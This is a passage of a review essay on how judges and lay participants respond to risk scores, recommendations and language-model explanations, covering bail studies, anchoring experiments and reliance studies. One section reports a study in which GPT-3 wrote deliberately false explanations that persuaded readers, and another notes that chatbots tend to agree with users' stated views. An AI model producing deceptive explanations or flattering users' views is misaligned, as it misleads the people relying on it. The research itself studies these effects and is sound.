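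Some of the decline in Kentucky could have other causes, such as the change to the state's risk formula in mid-2013. But a study that stopped after the first six months would have reported a much larger effect than one that began five years later. The timing of a study could also affect its results when courts use language models.

The influence of memos might fade for the same reason, if judges find that they learn little from them. But a memo saves the judge some writing, which a score does not, so a judge with a full docket may keep pasting from memos without expecting to learn anything. Experience could also make judges give up memos more readily than scores, because finding one invented precedent is a memorable reason to stop using a tool, and judges rarely find out that a particular risk score was misleading.

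### How a recommendation can work without informing anyone

The initial effect in Kentucky is puzzling because the law changed little about what judges knew. Before June 2011, a pretrial officer already phoned the judge after an arrest, described the case and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The law required the officer to state the risk level and attached a recommendation to it, but the formula for calculating risk stayed the same.

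Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. She compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not, across about 131,000 cases. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for the defendants who gained a recommendation. Some judges may not have used the risk levels before the law required it, so part of the increase could come from the prediction. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she estimates that the recommendation alone increased these decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff between moderate and high risk.

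She also looked at people facing misdemeanor charges who had no risk factors. Judges could easily see without a formula that these people were low risk, yet decisions not to require money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge could expect if a released defendant missed court or committed a crime. In her model, a judge sets money bail when

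P(detained with money bail) × cost of detention < P(misconduct without money bail) × blame for misconduct

Suppose money bail gives a defendant a 50% chance of staying in jail, and the judge rates the harm of that at 2, so the left side is 1. The judge thinks there is a 20% chance of misconduct and rates the blame for it at 10, so the right side is 2 and the judge sets money bail. If the legislature has recommended release, the judge can point to the recommendation when something goes wrong. If that lowers the blame to 4 while the judge's estimate of the risk stays at 20%, the right side falls to 0.8 and the judge does not set money bail.

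The results rule out the idea that recommendations affect judges only by giving them information about risk, but they don't establish that blame is the reason for the effect. Judges may have thought they should respect what the legislature wanted, or may have found it easier to follow the recommendation. Following it wasn't much easier, though, because a judge could override it by saying a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk".

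Other evidence gives the blame explanation some support. Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, which allowed longer sentences for high scorers and no reductions for anyone else, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient. Many judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a competitive partisan election, judges facing the vote became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little.

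If blame matters this much, both the source and the quality of written analysis may matter. A judge can defend a decision by citing a recommendation that the legislature wrote into law, as in Kentucky. A memo that the judge privately requested from a chatbot offers much less protection, and admitting to it could make the criticism worse. A memo that the court's own system gives to every judge would offer protection closer to that of the Kentucky recommendation.

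### When overrides improve on the algorithm

The Dane County trial measures the effect of showing a judge the score. It provides less evidence about whether judges are right when they depart from a recommendation, or whether some judges are better at it than others. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies these questions using 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's risk tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of these recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% overall. They did respond to the tool, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where its recommendation switched from release to detention.

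A judge may override a recommendation because she prefers to release more people than the tool's designers do, which isn't a mistake about risk. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among people the judge released − misconduct rate if the tool had released the same number

If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the researchers compared those 80 with the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. A positive result means that the judge chose less well than the tool would have. Some of the 80 with the lowest scores were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. This let the researchers use the records of judges who released nearly everyone below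 a given score to estimate how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

On average, the judges' discretion increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random whom to override. But the other 10% beat the tool. These are estimates for the judges as a group, because the data are too noisy to measure each judge's performance reliably.

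The better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data. The two groups also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The researchers then built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from the recorded facts. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they must have benefited from information the model lacked. The worse judges underperformed theirs, which suggests that the same kind of information made their decisions worse.

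The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors that a pretrial officer had noted. They were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on pretrial release. In a survey, they rated race and other demographic factors as far more important than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances.

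These findings seem to contradict the Dane County trial, in which the PSA alone did worse than the judge. The two studies used different tools in different places, and they also made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations under the county's own settings, which called for cash bail more often than the judge did. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release defendants at the same rate as each judge. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still recommend too much detention if local officials set its cutoff too low. A language model's memo usually gives a conclusion without a ranking or a cutoff, so a court that finds the memos too harsh can't correct them just by changing a cutoff.

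### The average across studies

The largest pooled estimate comes from a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that it covered 22 observational studies and found that risk tools reduced both incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). If 40% of defendants would be locked up without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 means about 30% would be locked up with one. If 30% would reoffend without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.85 means about 27% would reoffend with one.

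Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, though ten fewer people in jail out of every 100 would be a large change for most counties. A greater problem is that the tools may not have caused the reductions. Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Many studies of risk tools compare decisions before and after a court adopts one, and courts often adopt a tool as part of a wider reform. The Kentucky law was about 150 pages long and also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. Albright had to remove the affected offenses from her data because she could otherwise have mistaken the effects of a change in who was arrested for effects of the recommendations.

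The more careful studies don't all find small effects. The initial change in Kentucky was large, while the net change in Virginia and Dane County was close to zero. Kentucky's recommendation covered about 90% of defendants, and judges had previously released only 32% without money bail, so many decisions could change in the same direction. In Virginia and Dane County, judges became harsher toward some people and more lenient toward others. Many decisions can therefore change even when the average change is near zero, and this could also happen with memos.

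### Why judges override, and whether they would override a memo

Judges sometimes have information that the tool lacks. In the mid-Atlantic city, the report that accompanied the score included a detailed description of the charges, where the defendant lived and any concerns the pretrial officer had raised. The formula used none of this information. The best judges evidently made good use of such details.

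This reason would be much weaker if the advice were a memo. Judges in that city usually decided from the written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and a language model could read the same report. The judge would have an advantage only when something important came up in the courtroom or never reached the file. But a model that reads everything may also give weight to details that predict nothing. If the memo already takes the defendant's out-of-state address into account, a judge who would have overridden a score because of that address would have no reason to depart from the memo, and the same error would be counted as agreement.

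Judges also have aims other than preventing crime and missed court dates, as Virginia's judges did when they were lenient toward young defendants. But such aims can't explain every override. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and they still rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain.

A memo can weigh risk against other aims, so a conflict between risk and mercy would no longer be enough to make a judge depart from its advice. She could still think the memo gives youth too much or too little weight, and this kind of disagreement may be more common among judges whose views on punishment differ from those the model's writing tends to reflect.

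Habit and bias are the hardest reasons to separate from the others, because a judge who releases a young man may be following a considered principle or doing what she has always done. Judges in Kentucky returned to their old practices, which looks like habit. Judges in Virginia treated Black defendants more harshly than others with the same scores, which looks like bias, although the judges may have seen facts about those defendants that the researchers could not. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* found that judges vary greatly in how they use risk assessments in sentencing and are divided over them, so local custom probably matters too.

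Judges would keep these habits if they received memos instead of scores, but the habits might no longer produce overrides. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes judges who cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions at pretrial hearings. Such a judge can use a score only when it happens to be high. If she can write her own prompt, though, she can ask for a memo that supports the decision she already planned to make, and her ruling will match the advice. If the prompt were fixed, her habits would still show up as departures from the memo, as they do with scores.

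Two of the main reasons judges overrode scores would be weaker if the advice were a memo, and habit could be harder to see. Judges may therefore reject memos less often than they rejected scores. They might still reject bad memos, though, because a memo also gives them more to check.

### Whether judges relied on scores too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on risk tools or use them as mental shortcuts. They cite the frequent overrides, the null result in Dane County and the tools' declining influence in Virginia, and they think these findings should ease the fear that algorithms will lead judges to stop thinking for themselves.

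For risk scores, this is a reasonable reading of the averages. It is less certain as a claim about overreliance, meaning following wrong advice, because the mid-Atlantic results show that the number of overrides reveals little about their quality. The Dane County trial is better evidence, because more errors would have appeared if the judge had often followed wrong advice from the PSA. But better decisions in some cases could have hidden additional errors in others.

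One study came closer to a direct test, though it examined sentencing guidelines instead of risk scores. As Albright describes it, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) looked at cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Errors in either direction affected the sentences judges imposed, so some judges followed wrong numbers at least partway when those numbers had official standing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite this study as evidence of anchoring but don't discuss it as evidence about reliance on algorithms. Their review also omits both Kentucky studies, which found the largest initial response to a recommendation.

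Dyevre and Shahvaroughi do not extend their conclusion to written analysis. They excluded research on document generation and legal information retrieval. They also note that even for risk scores, the good studies cover only a few tools, almost all in the United States. Every judge in those studies received a number, a category or a short recommendation, and had to supply the reasons for the ruling themselves.

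## Experiments in which people receive a number as advice

A judge who gets a risk score in court may also be thinking about a prosecutor, a full docket and the next election, so it is hard to tell why the score changed a decision. In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same case, show a number to only some people, and compare their answers.

One reason a number changes a judgment is that it carries information. If a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court and a well-tested tool puts the chance at 40%, she has good reason to raise her estimate. Psychologists measure how far she moves with the weight on advice:

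weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a person first estimates 20%, sees a tool's figure of 40%, and moves to 26%, the weight she gives the tool is (26 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and 1 means she adopted its figure. If her estimates and the tool's were equally accurate on average and their errors were unrelated, the best weight would be 0.5, so her 0.3 would be too low.

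A number can also affect people when it carries no information. Anchoring is the tendency of numerical judgments to move toward a number seen beforehand. In the best-known demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The estimates moved toward the number on the wheel, although the right weight for it was zero. With real advice, a weight of 0.3 could reflect careful thought, anchoring or both.

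### Judges and random numbers

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes a legal version of this experiment with practicing judges and prosecutors in Germany, who had an average of thirteen years' experience. They read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, and then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The instructions described the demand as a random number. Those who saw the higher demand still gave longer sentences.

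Some participants might not have believed the instructions, so *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) also reports an experiment in which junior lawyers threw dice to set the demand themselves. The researchers had loaded the dice to produce the same two demands. The higher demand again led to longer sentences, although 79% of the lawyers said afterwards that the demand was irrelevant to their decision. In a related experiment, the demand influenced judges with experience of criminal cases about as much as those without it, and the experienced judges were more confident in their sentences.

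The effect also appears outside Germany and with numbers that don't come from dice. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (2015), Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie tested more than 600 trial judges in three countries on hypothetical cases. Judges awarded more compensation when they knew of a legal cap on damages, and gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years.

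*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants. It measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

| Comparison | Lay people | Legal professionals | Everyone | Everyone, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a number or saw none | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
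| Saw a high number or a low one | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

If the answers people give without an anchor follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.49 would move a typical answer to about the 69th percentile of those answers. Anchors affected professionals slightly less than lay people, but the differences were not statistically significant. The professional group included lawyers, arbitrators and some law students, so 0.49 is not an estimate for judges alone. The correction in the last column adjusts for studies with weak results that may not have been published.

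In the studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, the effect was 0.52 for irrelevant numbers and 0.59 for relevant ones. If people treated these numbers only as information, the irrelevant ones should have had almost no effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis that isn't restricted to law, also found a large average effect, but it found a reduced effect or none for numbers that were present but that nobody had asked people to consider.

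Englich prefers the explanation that considering a number brings to mind arguments that support it. On this account, a judge who asks herself whether nine months would be right first recalls facts that would justify nine months, and those facts are still fresh in her mind when she chooses a sentence. To test this, the researchers had legal professionals throw the dice that set the demand and then sort words on a screen as incriminating or exculpatory. The professionals sorted the incriminating words much faster after a high demand than after a low one.

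This evidence fits risk scores imperfectly. In most of these experiments, the anchor and the answer were in the same unit, such as months or money, but a score of 5 on a six-step scale is not an amount of bail or a length of sentence. Englich also describes a study in which a figure for the height of the Brandenburg Gate affected estimates of its height more than estimates of its width. A risk score may therefore anchor a judge's estimate of the risk more than her decision.

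### Risk scores in the laboratory

Laboratory studies of risk scores usually recruit lay people online, show them short profiles of real defendants and ask for predictions. The researchers know what happened to each defendant, so they can grade the answers. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants made 50 predictions and earned a bonus of up to $3 based on the Brier score:

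score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who predicts a 70% chance scores 0.91 if it happens and 0.51 if it doesn't, so a confident mistake lowers the score a lot.

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, then showed them a computer program's prediction and let them answer again. The researchers told participants the program was right 68% of the time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

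That figure makes people look more stubborn than they were, because someone who already agrees with the program has nothing to change. Guo and colleagues define reliance more narrowly, as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from one's own. If people had disagreed with the program in 30 of every 100 cases, for example, seven changes would mean that they switched to its answer in 23% of the disagreements. They would still have kept their own answer most of the time, perhaps because the accuracy figure was modest and they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice.

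Ben Green and Yiling Chen compared people who received an algorithm's risk predictions with a control group who did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the predictions made people more accurate, but that they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The profiles in such experiments usually contain only the facts the algorithm uses, whereas the best bail judges in real cases seemed to benefit from facts the tool lacked, so the result doesn't mean that judges should copy risk scores.

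People don't give every score the same weight, either, so an average weight on advice can hide differences between defendants. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) note in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that people in Green and Chen's experiment followed the algorithm more when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan found in a vignette study with judges that the effect of risk information depended on the defendant's wealth.

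### Forming a view before seeing the advice

If seeing a number early affects which facts come to mind, a judge might do better to form her own view first. Green and Chen (2019) tested this in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* by asking participants to estimate, from 0 to 100, how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. As Agudo and colleagues describe the results, the most accurate group made their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's and could then revise them, outperforming people who saw the algorithm's estimates first and people who never saw them.

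Software can also use a person's first estimate to determine whether to show advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, one version of the assistant showed its risk assessment only when the assessment was likely to be more accurate than the participant's own prediction. This worked better than always showing it. Asking for a first estimate also keeps the human and AI judgments separate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which argues for combining independent human and AI judgments, reanalyzes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting rearrest. Some participants saw the tool's prediction immediately, and others made their own first. The reanalysis uses only the second group, whose first predictions the tool could not have influenced.

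Agudo and colleagues studied the effect of wrong advice. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed toward guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the witnesses. One group saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the rating. Everyone could answer high, medium or low.

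In the case with wrong advice, 66% of the people who had not yet seen the rating judged correctly, compared with 37% of those who had. This is strong evidence that wrong advice does harm, but it doesn't show that early advice does more harm than late advice, because the more accurate group had not yet seen any. After that group saw the rating, only 43% of its final answers were correct. Chance could easily produce the difference between 43% and the other group's 37% in groups of about 75.

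Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong rating, but just 58 reached the correct answer while the rating was visible. The other 67 must have chosen "medium". They did not over-rely on the AI but still answered incorrectly, so a study that counted only agreement with the AI would have missed most of the wrong answers.

In the second experiment, 260 participants judged nine cases with clearer testimony, using a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average rating of guilt was 18 among people who had not seen the wrong advice and 28 among those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. If "high" counts as 100 and "low" as 0, the weight on advice was a little over 0.1 in both situations. This weight is small, but the testimony was so clear that the advice deserved almost none. Whether people saw the advice before or after making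 their own judgment again made no significant difference to their accuracy once they had seen it. All three misleading cases were judged correctly by 30% of those who saw the advice first and 31% of those who judged first.

So deciding first helped in Green and Chen's experiment but gave little protection in the other two experiments. One possible reason is that Green and Chen used predictions from a realistic algorithm, which were often helpful, while this comparison covers only cases in which the advice was wrong. But Agudo and colleagues describe a study by Buçinca and colleagues on choosing healthier meals, in which people who decided first resisted wrong AI advice better.

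Experiments on the order of sentencing demands have also had mixed results. In one of the experiments that Englich reviews, the prosecutor's demand had no anchoring effect on judges when the defense made its demand first. In a later experiment with 475 German law students, both sides' demands affected the sentence, but the order of the demands did not.

Laboratory experiments may also understate how often people follow scores at work. Agudo and colleagues modeled their task on RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the people it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. The officials see the rating first and then confirm or modify it, and a second person has to approve any change. This makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, so the 3.2% figure can't show how much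 the officials trust the tool.

### What changes when the advice is prose

Suppose a judge is inclined to detain the young shoplifter because he missed a court date last year. His score of 4 already counts the missed date and gives her no new way to think about it. A memo could give her a reason to discount the missed date, such as a hospital record from that day. It could also explain that, under the statute, the question is whether supervision would bring him back to court, not whether he is likely to miss a date if left alone. If she worries about his pending charge, the memo could address that too. Experiments that show people only a score can't measure how well such arguments work, because a score contains no arguments.

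To the extent that the effects of order are real, they plausibly hold for any kind of advice. Agudo and colleagues' participants saw a rating in words rather than a number, and the meal study didn't involve risk scores. The proposed mechanism should also work with prose, since a memo that recommends detention prompts a judge to think of reasons for it and supplies them too. But a judge who forms her own view before asking a chatbot also has to keep that view out of the prompt, because chatbots tend to agree with views their users express.

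Anchoring in the strict sense is the effect of a number on a numerical answer, so it would not apply directly to a memo on whether a search was lawful. It would apply to a memo that recommends $5,000 bail or eighteen months in prison, perhaps more strongly than to a risk score, because the recommendation is in the same unit as the judge's decision.

When judges decide on a sentence, the number in a memo may matter more than the reasoning around it. Englich describes an experiment in which judges read either strong or weak arguments for the defense, along with a high or low sentencing demand from the prosecutor. The judges could tell which arguments were strong, but only the prosecutor's demand had a detectable effect on their sentences. The experiment used three short arguments about a shoplifting case, so the reasoning in a detailed memo might have more influence.

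The findings about partial adjustment depend most on the advice being a number. A judge can move her own estimate three tenths of the way toward a risk estimate, but she can't adjust a ruling on a motion to exclude evidence by a fraction. A memo can make her less certain without changing her ruling, or it can lead her to reverse it. Weight on advice has no meaning for such rulings, so researchers have to use the agreement rate and error recovery instead.

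## Experiments comparing written explanations with bare answers and probabilities

A memo from a language model gives a judge an answer and reasons for it. To measure the effect of the reasons, researchers can give two groups the same answer and show only one group the reasons. They can also replace the reasons with a probability, which is closer to a risk score. The experiments below used quiz questions, puzzles, news headlines and predictions about strangers. The participants were online workers or students, not judges, and developers have since replaced most of the models.

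### Explanations make right and wrong answers more convincing

In early studies, people made better decisions when a program explained its advice. This seemed to confirm what researchers had hoped, that explanations would help people notice a program's mistakes because a bad reason should make them suspicious. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the program in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more would have helped them. They would have done better still by copying every answer.

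Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the program were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The comparison group saw the program's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to overall accuracy. But on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the program's answer did better when the program was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews they did better even when it was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

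The program was RoBERTa, an early language model that could choose an answer to an LSAT question but couldn't write a sensible argument for it. One of the researchers wrote the arguments instead, including arguments for the wrong answers, and kept each to two sentences at most.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports a similar test with text that GPT-4o wrote. 308 American adults each answered eight hard two-choice questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was right, whether a paragraph of explanation followed it, and whether three links to sources followed it. Each participant saw all eight combinations.

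| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When no explanation was given, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 percentage points when the answer was right and by nearly 5 when it was wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected the wrong one chose the right one. Explanations made this error recovery less common, lowering it from 21.8% to 17.2%.

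Explanations also made people more confident in both situations and less curious. Among people who saw a wrong answer, 65% wrote down a follow-up question when the answer came without an explanation or sources, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

Whether such explanations do more good than harm depends on how often the model is right. They raised accuracy by 11.0 points when the model's answer was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. By the accuracy formula used earlier for the 100 invented motions, they therefore improve overall accuracy as long as more than about 30% of the answers are right. In the experiment half were right, and overall accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%. A court would presumably buy a model that is right far more than half the time. If judges responded as these participants did, the explanations would make them more accurate on average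 but slightly more likely to err when a memo is wrong.

### Sources and contradictions

Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers, but it also produced the highest agreement with right answers. The combination would therefore give better overall accuracy than sources alone if the model were right more than about 57% of the time.

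Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may reflect that careful people click more. The links were also real and mostly accurate. A judge who never opens the cited cases would not get the same benefit from a link, and would not notice if a model had invented one of the cases.

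People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, though they usually still accepted it. Three of GPT-4o's twelve explanations for wrong answers were contradictory. In one, GPT-4o wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident and affected only three questions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

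### Tone and false reasons

If explanations work by persuading, more persuasive writing should make people follow advice more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people and GPT-4o. Participants saw a table of facts about a person and judged either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned above a certain income. This task resembles risk assessment more than those in the other experiments do, because the model predicted something about a person from a few recorded facts. One group saw only the model's prediction. The other three also read an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

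Marusich and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Compared with the prediction alone, neutral explanations raised reliance significantly, and somewhat persuasive ones raised it by an amount just short of significance. Extremely persuasive explanations had no clear effect, possibly because their exaggerated and manipulative language put readers off. The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would steadily raise reliance and lower accuracy.

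People followed GPT-4o more often but did not become more accurate, even though it was right about 70% of the time. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance came in cases where the prediction was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling which predictions to follow. If judges react similarly, a memo in a sober, neutral tone, which courts would probably ask for, may influence them more than one that argues forcefully.

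GPT-4o wrote those explanations in support of its own predictions. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3, a much older model, instead wrote reasons for verdicts that were sometimes deliberately false. The 1,192 American participants rated either news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw the AI's verdict on each statement, with or without a reason, and could change their rating.

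A false verdict with no reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, the false verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by a further 0.72. Reasons therefore made false advice more harmful, but in both cases the verdict alone had more than twice the effect of the added reason.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This doesn't necessarily mean that false reasons are more persuasive, because someone who already believes a true headline can raise their rating only a little when an honest explanation confirms it, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive one contradicts it.

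The researchers checked whether each reason, if true, would support the verdict. When it wouldn't, false explanations raised belief in false headlines by about a third of a point less, but there was no significant effect for true headlines. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking gave no detectable protection against false explanations. People who said they knew a lot about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a false explanation for it. The trivia results are less trustworthy because one of the paper's sample items counts it as true that an aircraft's black box is black, when these devices are orange.

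### How accurate people think an explained answer is

A judge could follow wrong memos because she overestimates how often memos are right, or because she can't tell which ones are right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both problems by asking 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

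The models calculate a probability for each possible answer, which users normally don't see. Steyvers and colleagues compared these probabilities with people's estimates using the AUC, which here measures how well a rating ranks right answers above wrong ones. The models' probabilities had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations had AUCs of only 0.59 or 0.60, not much better than guessing, so the explanations conveyed very little of the information in the probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also tended to think the models were more accurate than they were.

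In a second experiment, the models wrote long explanations, short ones, or a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single sentences). The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, so the experiment did not test anything close to the length of a two-page memo.

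Expressions of doubt were more useful. People gave lower estimates when a model wrote that it was not sure. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people's estimates were much closer to the truth. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they didn't know enough to find a better answer even when they could tell that the model's was doubtful.

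*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier experiment with confidence scores. The scores brought people's trust closer to the program's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell which of the answers with similar scores were right. A judge is better placed than these participants because she can look up the law when a memo expresses doubt, but only if she has time.

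### Prose against probabilities

Cohen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between prose and numbers. In their first experiment, 27 master's students chose the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They answered once alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either prose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from an image model called DCNet. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, slipped from 3.66 to 3.61. Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

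Two further experiments, one using visual puzzles and the other LSAT questions, gave different groups of students different kinds of support. Each group had 20 students, and each student answered ten questions. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

| Task | What came with the AI's answer | Agreement rate | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
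| Visual puzzles | Prose from the model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT questions | Prose from the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT questions | Prose from a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The accuracy column follows from the other two. For the model's prose on LSAT questions,

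accuracy = 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 53.5% + 19.0% = 72.5%

On the visual puzzles, students who read prose recovered from far fewer errors than students who saw probabilities, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The prose group also saw answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probability group saw answers from DCNet, so one group's wrong answers may have been more tempting than the other's.

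In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 produced all the answers, its own explanations and the probabilities, which makes the comparison fairer. Students who read its explanations were more likely to follow right answers and to correct wrong ones. They were the only group to beat 60%, the score they would have got by copying the AI every time. They scored 25.5 points higher than the students who saw probabilities. About 20 of those points came from following right answers more often, and the rest came from correcting wrong ones more often.

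This result is encouraging for written analysis, but the groups were very small. With 20 students and four wrong answers each, the recovery rate of 47.5% means that students corrected 38 of 80 errors, compared with 28 of 80 for students who saw probabilities. All of these errors occurred on the same few questions, so one unusual question could change the rates a lot. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for error recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake. Further tests support the difference in accuracy, which is more secure than the difference in recovery.

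The probabilities in the LSAT experiment were also poor. ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, so the probabilities did little to help students spot errors. The experiment shows that good written explanations can work better than poor probabilities, but it doesn't show how they would compare with numbers as well tested as the PSA's.

### The cost of checking

Why did prose seem to help with LSAT questions but not with visual puzzles? A likely reason is how much work it takes to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people who follow wrong advice are often making a choice about effort. They weigh the trouble of checking against the benefit of getting the answer right. One way to write this is that a person checks when

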